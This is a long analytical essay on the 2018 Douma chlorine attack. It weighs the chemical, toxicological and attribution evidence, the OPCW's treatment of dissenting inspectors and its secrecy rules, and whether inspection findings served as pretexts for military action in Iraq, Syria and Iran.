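Chlorine gas disappears within hours, so the laboratories looked for compounds that it leaves behind in wood, concrete and fabric. The main markers can come from more than one substance, and the FFM's term "reactive chlorine" includes household bleach, which somebody could have used to imitate an attack.

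| Substance acting alone | Bornyl chloride in conifer wood | Trichlorophenol | Tetrachlorophenol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chlorine gas | Yes | Yes | Yes, at high concentrations |
| Bleach | No | Yes | Not documented |
| Hydrochloric acid | Yes | No | No |

In a June 2018 email that WikiLeaks later published, a member of the FFM team objected that most of the chlorinated compounds were present only in parts per billion. Critics of the investigation took this to mean that the compounds could have come from bleach or ordinary contamination.

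A low trichlorophenol level does not by itself show that there was little chlorine gas, because the amount that forms also depends on how much raw material for it the wood contains. One laboratory tested for this by exposing pieces of the FFM's wood samples to concentrated chlorine. Trichlorophenol rose only fivefold in wood that had already reacted heavily, because little raw material was left, and a hundredfold in the least exposed wood. At Location 2, the heavily exposed pieces came from floor level, in the room under the cylinder and in the basement, and the less exposed ones came from about two metres up. A gas leak would produce this pattern because chlorine is 2.5 times as heavy as air, whereas someone splashing bleach would have had to recreate it.

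The IIT does not give the concentrations, however, so outsiders cannot compare them with those in ordinary buildings. The only control sample it describes, a piece of concrete from 20 metres down the street, had no reportable chlorinated phenols.

Conifer wood from the basement of Location 2 and from the bed at Location 4 contained both bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol. According to the IIT, chlorine gas is the only chemical that produces both by itself. A forger would have needed to treat the wood with acid, rinse it, and then treat it with bleach, using chemistry that was not common knowledge even among scientists in 2018. This is probably the best argument that the evidence was not forged with bleach. The argument would be stronger if outsiders could check the science behind it, but the footnote to the IIT's central claim refers only to "references 29-33", and the footnotes with those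 numbers cite the FFM's conclusions, not chemistry papers.

The IIT also relied heavily on tetrachlorophenol. It argued that bleach is not reactive enough to make this compound, and that wood preservatives containing it also contain a related compound that was absent from the samples. At Location 4, the tetrachlorophenol was in samples the FFM itself collected from a pillow cover and from paint on the wall behind the bed. At Location 2, it was in concrete that a third party collected on 8 April but that did not reach a laboratory until 24 July. The IIT says it reconstructed who held the sample in between.

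One of the FFM's results does not fit this argument well. Dust from a tunnel leading to the hospital also contained tetrachlorophenol, along with three insecticides and a herbicide. Some casualties said they had been exposed at the tunnel entrance, so gas may have drifted there. But the IIT holds that the compound forms only in very concentrated chlorine, and concrete from the street across from Location 2 contained only weaker markers. The IIT does not discuss the tunnel dust. This one sample does not outweigh the pattern inside the two buildings, but it suggests that tetrachlorophenol had another source in Douma. The claim that only chlorine gas can explain the compound is too strong.

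Russia complained that the two laboratories had found the same chlorinated compound in only one of 33 samples. That compound was bornyl chloride, and the IIT reports that a second laboratory confirmed it in the wood from the bed. The OPCW replied to Russia that it considered each laboratory's findings factual, but did not explain why they differed. Differences in method or sensitivity might explain the mismatch.

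Other evidence of chlorine does not depend on these compounds. The FFM had taken a copper wire from the room under the terrace, and the IIT sent it to a forensic laboratory. The laboratory found that the wire's green coating was typical of exposure to chlorine and not of natural or salt corrosion. In a video from about an hour after the attack, the end of the yellow cylinder at Location 2 looks white. The IIT interpreted this as frost, which forms when a liquefied gas escapes quickly and cools its container.

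Chlorine gas was therefore very probably present at both sites. Russia itself told the OPCW in 2019 that it did not challenge the possible presence of molecular chlorine on the cylinders.

### What killed the victims

The dissenters' best evidence concerns the deaths. According to minutes that WikiLeaks published in December 2019, toxicologists told OPCW staff in June 2018 that the symptoms did not match chlorine exposure. They said the heavy foaming at the victims' mouths would not have developed in the few hours before the videos were made. They also thought it very unlikely that people would have collapsed together in the apartments when cleaner air was so close. An early FFM draft, quoted in Bellingcat (2020), stated that the team could not reconcile the symptoms with a chlorine-type agent. It offered two possible explanations: a more toxic chemical had gone undetected, or the deaths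 were unrelated to chemicals.

The IIT replied that chlorine's effects depend on the dose. At 25 to 50 parts per million, fluid builds up in the lungs over three to four hours, which is close to what the toxicologists described. Above 400 parts per million, people die within minutes, and the IIT had information that the concentration at Location 2 reached at least 1,000. In two independent computer models, gas from the terrace cut off escape from the top floor in about 20 seconds and reached lethal levels on every floor within three minutes.

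Russia had asked how 60 to 70 kilograms of chlorine, escaping through a three-centimetre opening into a well-ventilated room, could kill people two floors below. The quantity would have been sufficient. Sixty kilograms of chlorine makes about 20 cubic metres of pure gas, enough to fill 20,000 cubic metres at 1,000 parts per million, which is several times the volume of a small apartment block. The main uncertainty is where the gas went and how fast. The models, which the IIT did not publish, show that it could have spread quickly enough, but they assume that it came from the cylinder.

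The IIT also offered an explanation for the positions of the bodies. People in eastern Ghouta had learned to go to upper floors in a gas attack because chlorine sinks, and the IIT thinks some of the victims left the basement and climbed towards the source of the gas. UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* quotes Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, as saying that both the basement and the upper floors "were lethal places to stay".

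A toxicologist new to the case read anonymised accounts from 55 people for the IIT and concluded that they fitted a rapid release of concentrated chlorine. The IIT attributed contorted limbs and loss of bladder control to seizures from lack of oxygen. It also listed constricted pupils, which are better known as a sign of nerve agents, among the signs visible in the videos, but did not explain why chlorine would cause them. The laboratories found no nerve agent in the prioritised environmental samples or in blood plasma from survivors, but they had no samples from the dead. The IIT conceded that none of the symptoms is unique to chlorine, and did not discuss the toxicologists' advice of 2018.

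Chlorine remains the best explanation for the deaths, because it was in the building and no one has identified another poison. But investigators inferred the cause of death from testimony, videos and models, and outsiders would need to see those models to judge how well the inference addresses the earlier toxicologists' doubts.

### Testing for a staged attack

Syria and Russia maintained that rebels and the White Helmets had staged the attack. The IIT broke this claim into separate possibilities and tested each one:

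- **A drop from a neighbouring building.** Location 2 had no taller neighbour. At Location 4 the difference in height was at most 16 metres, and when outside institutions dropped a replica cylinder that far onto a replica roof, it did not break through.
- **A launch from the ground.** Jaysh al-Islam owned large improvised mortars known as hell cannons, but a projectile must fit the barrel closely. The cylinders' fixed fins spanned 75 centimetres, more than twice the width of the body. The IIT found no trace of a rocket motor.
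- **Bleach.** Soaking the fabrics at Location 4 in strong bleach would probably have washed out most of the chlorinated phenols it produced. A forger would also have had to guess where inspectors would take samples two weeks later.
- **Bodies from elsewhere.** The IIT saw no wounds from blows or shrapnel in the videos. Rescuers carried out bodies that were fully stiff in the early hours of 8 April, which put the deaths no more than 9 to 16 hours earlier. That rules out people killed on previous days, but not people who had died elsewhere earlier on 7 April.

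The chemical evidence cannot exclude the possibility that somebody carried real chlorine cylinders into the buildings and opened them, which is roughly what Syria alleged about Location 4. Chlorine released this way would still leave chemical markers, so the case against this account depends on the dents, the holes and the practical difficulty. At two sites, the perpetrators would have had to get heavy finned cylinders up several flights of stairs, and through a narrow door or window at Location 2, without being noticed and during a bombardment.

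Syria took the FFM to a warehouse in Douma that it said rebels had used to make chemical weapons. The inspectors found ingredients for explosives and one yellow cylinder, which Syria said held chlorine. They did not sample the cylinder because its valve was unsafe to handle. It had no cradle, and a protective cap still covered the valve. The IIT could not establish what the cylinder contained or whether it was connected to the attack. Rebels may therefore have had chlorine, but the capped cylinder is not evidence that they used it.

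The IIT repeatedly notes that it found no evidence of staging and that Syria and Russia supplied none. Their failure to supply any counts against them, since their forces had controlled the town from 8 April and Syria had said it was keeping the cylinders for its own investigation. That the IIT found none itself is weaker evidence, because Syria never let it visit Douma. By comparing photographs, the IIT also found that somebody had turned over the cylinder on the terrace and removed most of the cradle between 8 and 21 April, before the FFM arrived. It considered this immaterial, presumably because it had authenticated images from the first night and the next day.

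### From a helicopter to the Syrian air force

Fourteen witnesses placed the attack between 19:10 and 19:40. Flight observation data showed five Mi-8 or Mi-17 transport helicopters leaving Dumayr airbase in the minutes before and during the attack, and five circling over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. Dumayr is 32 kilometres away, a flight of about 8 to 15 minutes. Rebels had no aircraft, and the IIT found no sign of Western coalition aircraft over the town.

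This leaves Syria and Russia, which both flew such helicopters during the offensive. The IIT had no conclusive information that any air force other than Syria's was operating the helicopters seen that evening. It also relied on similar cylinders and cradles found at Ltamenah and Saraqib, where it had already blamed Syrian helicopters. Anyone who rejects those earlier attributions will give this evidence less weight, but if the cylinders fell from the air, the case for a Syrian helicopter does not depend on it.

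The IIT was more cautious about individual responsibility. At least two sources said officers at Dumayr had discussed using chlorine that evening and that Brigadier-General Souheil al-Hassan, who led the elite Tiger Forces, had requested the munitions. The IIT could not corroborate these claims and did not rely on them. It concluded that the helicopter was operating under the control of the Tiger Forces, but could not establish who gave the order. It also could not establish whether one helicopter dropped both cylinders or two dropped one each.

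## Dissent and independence inside the OPCW

Much of the public dispute over Douma was about the OPCW's own conduct. In 2019, complaints by two OPCW inspectors became public, and their supporters said that managers had suppressed evidence to suit the governments that had bombed Syria. This accusation combines three claims: that the finding of a chlorine attack is false, that the OPCW treated dissenting staff unfairly, and that foreign governments influenced its work. Any of them could be true without the others. For example, the OPCW could have treated the inspectors unfairly and come under heavy political pressure, yet still have been right about the attack.

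Campaigners seldom distinguished between the claims. A Statement of Concern publicised by the Courage Foundation, a group close to WikiLeaks, called Douma another "fraudulent manipulation of facts to justify political and military actions" and compared it with the case for war in Iraq. The statement came from the Berlin Group 21, a campaign whose directors included José Bustani. He had run the OPCW until the United States pressed the other members to dismiss him.

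### The removal of José Bustani

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term was due to end, the member states renewed it by acclamation until May 2005. In February 2002 the American ambassador to the OPCW asked him to resign. The US government accused him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. According to al-bab's *Alex the Whistleblower*, Bustani thought the real reason was that he had been talking to Iraq about joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have weakened American claims about the threat from Saddam Hussein's weapons.

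The United States first asked the Executive Council to call for Bustani's resignation. On 21 March 2002, 17 members voted in favour, 5 against and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed the votes of two thirds of all Council members. The United States then called for a special session of the Conference, where abstentions do not count. On 22 April, 48 of the 98 states that took part voted to dismiss Bustani, 7 voted against and 43 abstained, so he was removed. The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget and had threatened to stop paying unless he went, which may explain why so many governments abstained.

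Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. The OPCW argued that its highest body had made a political decision, which the tribunal had no power to review. The tribunal disagreed in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, and held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision "even if it is based on political considerations".

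The judges accepted that the Conference had met properly and had broad powers over the Secretariat. But they found its reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague" and held that Bustani had received no procedural guarantee. They wrote that officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change" if member states could dismiss a Director-General at will. The judges set the decision aside and awarded Bustani his salary up to May 2005 and €50,000 in moral damages. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he meant to donate to an OPCW programme for developing countries.

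Member states need some way to remove a failing Director-General. The OPCW told the tribunal that a loss of confidence in its head put the whole organisation at risk. The legal commentary *Casenote* points out that the head of an international organisation is more than an employee. The tribunal did not rule out dismissal for grave misconduct, but said the official must first be able to answer the charges before an independent and impartial body.

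The judges found that the Conference had acted at the "insistent request" of one powerful member and without due process. They did not establish whether Bustani had managed the OPCW well, or whether the Americans wanted him out because of Iraq. Having found the dismissal unlawful, they did not need to examine his other arguments, including his allegation about the American funding threat. The ruling could not restore the independence that the OPCW had lost. Bustani did not ask for his job back, and the organisation paid the damages from a budget funded by every member.

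### Whelan's draft and the interim report

Brendan Whelan, an Irish chemist, joined the OPCW in 1998, left in 2011 and returned in 2015. Douma was his first FFM assignment. He had not completed the training for field work, so he stayed at the command post in Damascus, where he planned the sampling and began a report. He later said that he had written the draft "independently, with some input from team members". According to Maté (2026), Whelan's colleagues, including the team leader, had approved the draft. Maté's article, *‘Highly Protected’*, appeared in The Grayzone, a news site that has championed the dissenters.

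In June 2018 managers proposed a shorter version of Whelan's draft. Al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* compares both texts with the interim report published on 6 July. Whelan's draft had 116 pages, the managers' version had 34, and the interim report had 26. Most of the difference was in the annexes. Without them, the three texts had 30, 16 and 11 pages. Much of what the managers cut from the main text reappeared in the final report of March 2019.

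| Passage in Whelan's draft | What happened to it |
| --- | --- |
| Chemical reactions in the wood samples | Cut, then restored in the final report |
| A soggy bed slat under one cylinder, with the most chlorinated compounds of any wood sample | Cut, then restored almost word for word |
| Events as witnesses described them | Cut, then restored with five more witnesses |
| The likely path of one cylinder | Speculative parts cut; the final report used three outside experts |
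| Victims' symptoms and possible causes of death | Cut; the final report used later consultations with toxicologists |
| How gas from the roof could have spread down the stairwell | Cut and never restored |

The stairwell passage would have helped the case for a chlorine attack, because it explained how gas from a rooftop cylinder could have reached people on lower floors. Its disappearance does not fit the theory that managers removed only evidence against an attack.

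Whelan had better grounds for objecting to changes in wording. On 22 June he emailed the Director-General's chief of cabinet to complain that selective cuts had introduced "an unintended bias". In his draft, he wrote that the cylinders "might have been" the source of the chemical, and the managers changed this to "likely". They also described the levels of chlorinated compounds as "high", although most were present only in parts per billion. These changes went beyond editing for length because they made the evidence sound stronger than Whelan, the draft's main author, thought it was.

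His protest seems to have worked. The OPCW never published the managers' version, and the interim report omitted the disputed phrases. The final report called the cylinders a "possible" source and did not describe the levels as high. It also adopted his correction of a technical term.

The team argued again in the last days before publication. Its leader, Sami Barrek, removed a reference to the low concentrations of the chlorinated compounds. One investigator warned that without it readers might jump to a "simplistic conclusion", and another asked whether Barrek was overruling the team. Barrek answered that most of the team supported him and that he could decide alone if necessary. A colleague suggested mentioning "trace levels" as a compromise. The published report left out the word "trace" but said work was continuing to establish the significance of the compounds.

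The OPCW later reported that Whelan had confirmed in writing that he agreed to the interim report. This counts against the claim that the interim report was a fraud imposed on its authors. But his contract ended in August 2018, six months before the final report came out, so his agreement could not cover that report.

### What the final report left out

On 6 June 2018 Whelan and three other OPCW staff met the toxicologists who doubted that chlorine had killed the victims. They talked for about an hour, mainly about whether exhuming bodies would produce useful evidence. Nobody took minutes. Whelan wrote up his notes in August, shortly before he left, and asked the others to correct them. Marc-Michael Blum, the head of the OPCW laboratory, accepted that the circumstances of the deaths did not match chlorine. But he thought the notes gave too much weight to the experts' remark about a staged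 attack, since the experts had seen only public videos and photographs. Whelan made the wording more neutral but pointed out that the staff had also told the experts what symptoms witnesses had reported and how quickly they began.

The final report cited consultations with five toxicologists in September and October 2018 but did not mention the June meeting. Al-bab defends the omission by arguing that the June meeting was informal and that the experts may not have been the best qualified, since three were clinical pharmacologists and the fourth was a chemist. These are reasons to give their opinion less weight, but not to leave it out. Because the report listed its expert consultations, readers could reasonably assume the list was complete. The omission is the best-supported part of the complaint about suppressed evidence, even though the report did not say chlorine had killed anyone.

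The OPCW gave a different reason for excluding Ian Henderson's engineering assessment, which concluded that somebody had probably placed the cylinders by hand. Officials said this conclusion bore on who was responsible, which was outside the FFM's mandate, and told Henderson to pass his work to the IIT. They applied this limit unevenly, because the final report included outside experts' conclusion that falling cylinders could have caused the damage, which also points towards a culprit if only one side has aircraft. The IIT did not answer Henderson until 2023.

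### The leaks of 2019

Henderson's assessment appeared on about 13 May 2019 on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, convened by Piers Robinson, a former journalism professor. Henderson had written only about probabilities, but the Working Group declared it "beyond reasonable doubt" that the attack had been staged. Two days after the leak the OPCW suspended Henderson and had him escorted from the building.

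In October Whelan, a former FFM member, presented documents under the name "Alex" to a private panel organised by the Courage Foundation in Brussels. The panel members said they were convinced. Bustani had not attended, but he called the evidence "convincing" after a briefing. WikiLeaks did not publish the first of the documents until 23 November, so for several weeks the public had only descriptions from Whelan's supporters, some of which were misleading. According to reports of what he had said, the draft described Douma as "a non chemical-related event". The draft actually gave this as only one of two possible explanations for the deaths, and said the team had too little evidence to choose between them.

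The panel wanted everyone who had worked on Douma to give their views at a meeting of the member states. Syria proposed such a debate at the Conference that autumn, and only Russia, China, Iran, Venezuela, Belarus and Nicaragua supported it. The request to hear dissenting inspectors was reasonable, but it came from the government under suspicion, so other states easily treated it as propaganda.

### The confidentiality inquiry

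The OPCW spent seven months investigating the leak. Its external investigators interviewed 29 people and examined emails and other electronic records. The OPCW published the results in February 2020, calling Henderson "Inspector A" and Whelan "Inspector B".

According to the inquiry, Henderson was not a member of the FFM and had played only a minor supporting role. In July 2018 he contacted companies about a study of the cylinders without permission, and the FFM's team leader told him to stop. He then engaged university professors and told them that the OPCW had officially hired them. He later got written authorisation from a senior official who did not know about the team leader's instruction. Henderson said that he would give the university only public material, but the USB drive he handed over contained information classified as Highly Protected, the OPCW's most secret category. He also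 showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

Whelan was accused of continuing to discuss Highly Protected information with OPCW staff after he left, including some who had no need to know it. The investigators found insufficient evidence that either man had given Henderson's assessment to the website, but they complained that neither had cooperated. Whelan had responded with questions and demands about the procedure. The Grayzone challenged the official picture of the two men in an article that the Ron Paul Institute reprinted as *New leaks shatter OPCW’s attacks on Douma whistleblowers*. The article cited a written account of the dispute that Henderson had submitted to members of the UN Security Council.

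Henderson probably did break the rules, if the inquiry described the USB drive correctly. But Fernando Arias, the Director-General, went further and told the member states that the two men had "manifestly incomplete information" and that their conclusions were therefore "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". The FFM had done most of its analysis after both men stopped working on the case, so they could easily have missed something important. That was a reason to check their conclusions against the later evidence, but it did not show that the conclusions were false. An inquiry into who had shared secret files could not establish how a cylinder had got onto a roof. Arias had in effect used a breach of confidentiality as evidence about the attack, much as his critics used unfair treatment of the inspectors as evidence about it.

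### Judgment No. 5122

The OPCW censured Whelan and barred him from working there again. He took the case to the ILO tribunal that had ruled for Bustani. In Judgment No. 5122, the tribunal set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 because the organisation had not properly told Whelan the charges before punishing him. Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated* reports that the tribunal awarded him €20,000 in moral damages and €2,000 in costs. Whelan had initially asked for €350,000. The judgment appears to date from late 2025, since al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right*, published in May 2026, places it six months earlier. The judgment attracted almost no attention until Maté published an article by Whelan about it on 30 April 2026.

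In a later article, Whelan claims that the OPCW's own submissions confirmed that it had withheld critical evidence, targeted the dissenters unfairly, and refused to engage with them.

He is referring to the opinion of the June toxicologists. Maté quotes the OPCW as telling the tribunal that this information "was not included in the Final Report". The OPCW said this while accusing Whelan of putting Highly Protected information in two letters to the Director-General. The statement confirms the omission, which anyone could have seen since 2019 by comparing the leaked minutes with the final report. It does not explain why officials left the opinion out, or show that the toxicologists were right.

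Whelan has better evidence that managers refused to engage with him. He wrote to Arias in March 2019, two months before the leak, and got no answer. When he tried to arrange a meeting in April, he says, the chief of cabinet told him to send another letter. If so, the OPCW later accused him over a letter that one of its senior officials had told him to send. Arias replied in June by reminding Whelan of his secrecy agreement. In August Whelan asked two former colleagues to help him raise the toxicologists' opinion. They forwarded his message to the chief of cabinet, who answered that the Director-General's instructions were "to not engage with this person". The leak inquiry had begun by then, and an employer may sensibly tell staff to avoid contact with a suspect, so that instruction is easier to defend than the earlier silence.

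The OPCW also told the tribunal that Whelan had no right in mid-July 2018 to see member states' questions about the interim report, because he had handed over his Douma materials on 12 July. But Arias's June 2019 letter, as Whelan quotes it, said that he had remained part of the team until the handover was complete, by 3 August. As the interim report's main author, Whelan should probably have helped to answer questions about it.

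Al-bab replies that the tribunal considered only the disciplinary procedure, not whether Whelan was right about Douma. Almassian, who supports Whelan, also says the tribunal did not settle the dispute over the evidence. But al-bab goes too far in suggesting that nothing was wrong with the inquiry's conclusions about Whelan, because a censure set aside for lack of due process leaves the charges unproven. Whelan says the OPCW punished him for contributing to the leak, but the published report had found insufficient evidence that he leaked the assessment and instead blamed him for other disclosures. Proper notice of the charges would have made clear which of these he had to answer.

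The unfair treatment matters to outsiders deciding whether to believe the finding. They cannot repeat most of the work, so they rely partly on the assumption that people inside the OPCW could raise objections and get answers. Evidence that managers ignored a well-informed critic weakens that assumption, though it does not change the chemistry of the wood samples or the dents in the cylinders. The IIT later re-examined the case with more evidence, so readers can believe the attack happened without trusting how managers edited the FFM's reports in 2018. But the IIT belonged to the same Secretariat under the same Director-General, so it was a less independent check than an outside review would have been.

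### Pressure from governments

Whelan believes that a few people in key positions served "powerful external actors". The United States, Britain and France had an interest in the result, since they had bombed Syria a week before the inspectors entered the apartment block. The chief of cabinet who received Whelan's email in June 2018 was British. According to Whelan, the chief of cabinet who handled his 2019 request for a meeting had been France's representative to the OPCW at the time of the air strikes. The Convention forbids OPCW staff to take instructions from any government, and their nationality is not evidence that they did. Even so, the OPCW should not have let a former diplomat from one of those countries decide whether Whelan's complaint reached the Director-General.

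One investigator's email from July 2018 mentioned "pressures and expectations from all sides". Some of that pressure came from Russia. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence agents trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car park next to its headquarters. On 26 April 2019, Russia sent the OPCW a letter whose points about the cylinders closely resembled Henderson's. His assessment did not appear online until more than two weeks later, and al-bab suspects that Russia already had a copy, but Russian engineers could have reached similar conclusions from the same photographs.

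Bustani's dismissal makes it more plausible that a large contributor could influence the OPCW, because one had done so before. But removing a Director-General takes a public vote, whereas changing a laboratory result or an engineering study requires the cooperation of people who would know it was false. Critics would need evidence of an instruction, threat or reward connected with the Douma report to show that a government had shaped its finding.

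### What secrecy protected and what it cost

The OPCW had good reasons for secrecy, as the attempted break-in from the car park shows. Governments and companies give it sensitive information about their chemicals, and in 2018 its deputy head said that its procedures assured states that this information was "fully protected at all times" (OPCW, 2018). In Syria, secrecy also protected witnesses. Those who described a government attack could have put themselves or their relatives in danger, and Assad's forces controlled Douma from April 2018. The OPCW also withheld the names of its outside experts so that nobody could pressure them.

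But the rules also barred staff from speaking publicly about their work without permission, even after they left, and allowed them to discuss it inside the organisation only with colleagues who needed to know. Outsiders therefore had to take the official conclusions largely on trust, and most of the internal papers they could read were ones that critics had chosen to release. When Henderson's assessment leaked, nobody outside could compare it with the three unpublished studies that contradicted it.

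Secrecy also made the internal dispute worse. Henderson did not see the outside experts' studies, and Whelan had no access to evidence gathered after he left. The OPCW then dismissed their views because their information was incomplete, although its own rules were partly responsible. Short contracts added to the problem. The OPCW usually hires people for three years, with extensions up to seven in total, to keep bringing in new expertise. Whelan's contract ran out in the middle of the investigation, while his objections were still unresolved, and staff could no longer lawfully brief him.

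A small disclosure can sometimes end an argument. In April 2018 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read from a confidential laboratory report on the Salisbury poisoning that mentioned traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical. He suggested that BZ, rather than a Russian nerve agent, had poisoned the victims. A few days later the OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample it had included to check the laboratory's work. This gave outsiders an innocent explanation for the result without exposing a witness.

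After the Douma leaks, however, the OPCW mainly tightened its confidentiality rules. In February 2020 it promised to give staff more confidentiality training, have them sign an acknowledgement of the rules each year, and review whether its code of conduct needed more duties of secrecy. None of the measures it announced then gave inspectors a better way to record disagreement with a report. By 2024 the Secretariat had also introduced a new classification level, "OPCW OFFICIAL", according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024).

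## When a finding becomes a pretext

Critics of the OPCW said it had shaped its Douma report to justify air strikes that had already happened. A more common accusation is that a government had already decided to attack and cited an inspectors' report as cover. To show that the report was a pretext, critics have to show that the government would have done much the same thing, at much the same time, without it.

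This test concerns something that did not happen, so the evidence is indirect. Earlier military plans are relevant, but armed forces plan for many wars they never fight, and an order with a date is much stronger evidence than a plan alone. It helps to know whether the government named a condition beforehand and held back when the other side met it. A government acting on a finding should care whether the finding is right, so it should usually accept further inspection unless waiting is dangerous. Leaders sometimes say afterwards what they would have done.

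Timing by itself does little to prove that a finding was a pretext, though it is the evidence people cite most. Bombers that take off the day after a report must have been ready before it, but a government that sincerely meant to attack only if inspectors reported a breach would also have had them ready.

| Case | Report or verdict | Military action | State of inspections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
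| Iraq, 1998 | UNSCOM's report, 15 December | Bombing from 16 December | UNSCOM left and never returned |
| Iraq, 2003 | Blix's third briefing, 7 March | Invasion from 19 March | UNMOVIC wanted more months |
| Syria, 2018 | None until the FFM's reports, months later | Air strikes, 14 April | The FFM had not yet reached Douma |
| Iran, 2025 | IAEA Board's verdict, 12 June | Israeli attacks from 13 June | The IAEA had planned a visit for 13 June |

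### Iraq in 1998 and 2003

In November 1998 President Bill Clinton called off an attack on Iraq at the last moment because Iraq had promised to cooperate fully with UNSCOM again. He said he would act without further warning if Iraq broke the promise. On 15 December Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who headed UNSCOM, reported that Iraq had not kept its word. Most inspections of monitored sites had gone smoothly, but Iraq had withheld documents and blocked a search of a Ba'ath Party office. The next day, while the Security Council was still discussing the report, American and British forces began four days of bombing.

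There were reasons for suspicion. The House of Representatives was about to vote on impeaching Clinton and postponed the debate because of the bombing. American newspapers reported that US officials had helped to shape Butler's wording, which Butler denied. The IAEA reported the same week that Iraq had cooperated well enough for the agency's nuclear inspections, but Clinton relied on Butler's report. Clinton said he acted quickly because he did not want to start a campaign during Ramadan, which was a few days away.

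Even so, Butler's report was probably not a pretext. Clinton had held back in November when Iraq accepted his condition, which suggests that he would have held back again if Butler had reported full cooperation. If American officials did influence the text, they corrupted a finding, which is a serious fault but different from using one as a pretext. They would have had less reason to influence it if Clinton had been willing to bomb whatever Butler wrote.

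The 2003 war fits the definition much better. In July 2002 the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service returned from Washington and told a Downing Street meeting that American officials now saw military action as inevitable. On 31 January 2003, when Blix had given only the first of his three briefings, President Bush told Tony Blair, the British prime minister, that the campaign was pencilled in for 10 March. Bush's final ultimatum, on 17 March, gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave the country, a demand Iraq could not have met by producing documents or destroying missiles.

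Two leading supporters of the war later suggested that they had reasons for it besides weapons of mass destruction. Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, said in May 2003 that officials had settled on the weapons because they were the one reason everyone could agree on. Blair told the BBC in 2009 that he would still have thought it right to remove Saddam had he known there were no such weapons, though he would have needed different arguments.

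The pencilled-in invasion date is weaker evidence of a pretext than it looks, because an army cannot wait in the desert indefinitely. Blix also acknowledged that military pressure had helped produce Iraq's cooperation. But the Iraq Inquiry concluded that Britain joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that most of the Security Council wanted inspections to continue.

Britain's position also complicates the definition, because the same finding can be a pretext for a leader and a genuine reason for the people whose votes the leader needs. The government's legal case depended on Iraq being in further breach of its obligations, and Blair needed the support of the House of Commons, which he won by 412 votes to 149. Without a finding against Iraq, he might still have wanted to join the war but been unable to.

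### Syria in 2018

The FFM had no findings yet when the United States, Britain and France carried out their strikes in April 2018, so the three governments could not have used its findings as a pretext. They relied on their own assessments, which drew on videos, witnesses and intelligence. Two days before the strikes, James Mattis, the US defence secretary, told Congress that he believed there had been a chemical attack and that officials were still looking for the actual evidence.

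The reports from Douma do seem to have caused the strikes. Less than two weeks earlier, President Trump had said he wanted American troops out of Syria. A year before, he had ordered missiles fired at a Syrian airbase three days after the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. The 2018 strikes hit three sites and ended the same night, which suggests the governments were not looking for an excuse to join the war against Assad.

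By that test, the strikes were not a pretext, but the three governments still acted before inspectors could check the claim. Inspectors were due within days, and a short delay would have made little military difference. The FFM's final report, however, was almost eleven months away and could not have named Syria as responsible. Striking first also made it easier for Russia and Syria to challenge whatever the inspectors found.

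### What the IAEA reported about Iran

In November 2024, the IAEA's Board asked for a full assessment of possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran, due by spring 2025. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, delivered it on 31 May 2025 as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

The assessment covered four sites that Iran had never declared. The agency concluded that three had been part of a structured nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, partly with undeclared material. It could not tell whether Iran had used up that material, mixed it with declared stocks or kept it outside inspection. Iran had also stored unknown nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at the Turquzabad warehouse site until 2018, then moved it elsewhere. But the agency found "no credible indications" that such a programme was still running, according to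 the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, which called the evidence of past violations clear but not new.

Iran's declared uranium alarmed many governments more. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent. Iran's stock at 60 per cent had grown from about 275 to 409 kilograms since February, according to Just Security. Enriching uranium from 60 to 90 per cent is quick. But the non-compliance verdict did not cover this stock, because Iran had declared it and inspectors were monitoring it.

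In its resolution of 12 June (IAEA 2025), the Board based its non-compliance verdict on the undeclared sites. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. The second finding described the limits of the agency's knowledge, but readers could easily take it as an accusation that Iran had diverted some. The Board supported the talks then under way between Iran and the United States, but it did not repeat the conclusion that there was no sign of a current secret programme. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution, and two of the 35 members did not vote, according to DW.

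Grossi had told the Board a few days earlier that the agency could not determine whether Iran's activities were peaceful. After the bombing began, he told CNN that the agency had no "proof of a systematic effort" to build a weapon, as quoted in DefenseMirror's *IAEA Chief Admits No Evidence of Iranian Nuclear Weapons* (2025). He also said Iran had enough material for several warheads but that this "should not be equated with a nuclear weapon", according to Fox News' *IAEA chief on alarming state of Iran's nuclear program*. His statements are consistent because having the material for a bomb is different from building one, and inspectors can measure uranium much more easily than they can learn a government's intentions.

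### Whether the vote was a pretext

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the morning after the vote. Iranian foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baqaei said Israel had used the resolution as a "final pretext", according to the Shafaq News article *Iran slams IAEA chief over “biased” reporting about nuclear program*.

There is strong evidence that Israel would have attacked without the resolution. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said on the day of the attack that he had ordered the elimination of Iran's nuclear programme in November 2024 and had planned the strike for late April (Ynet, *Netanyahu*). Grossi had not yet delivered his assessment by then. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a New York Times report, says that Israel had a plan to attack in May that needed American help, and that Trump decided against it in April because Iran had agreed to talks. The United States also began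 evacuating staff from the region the day before the Board voted.

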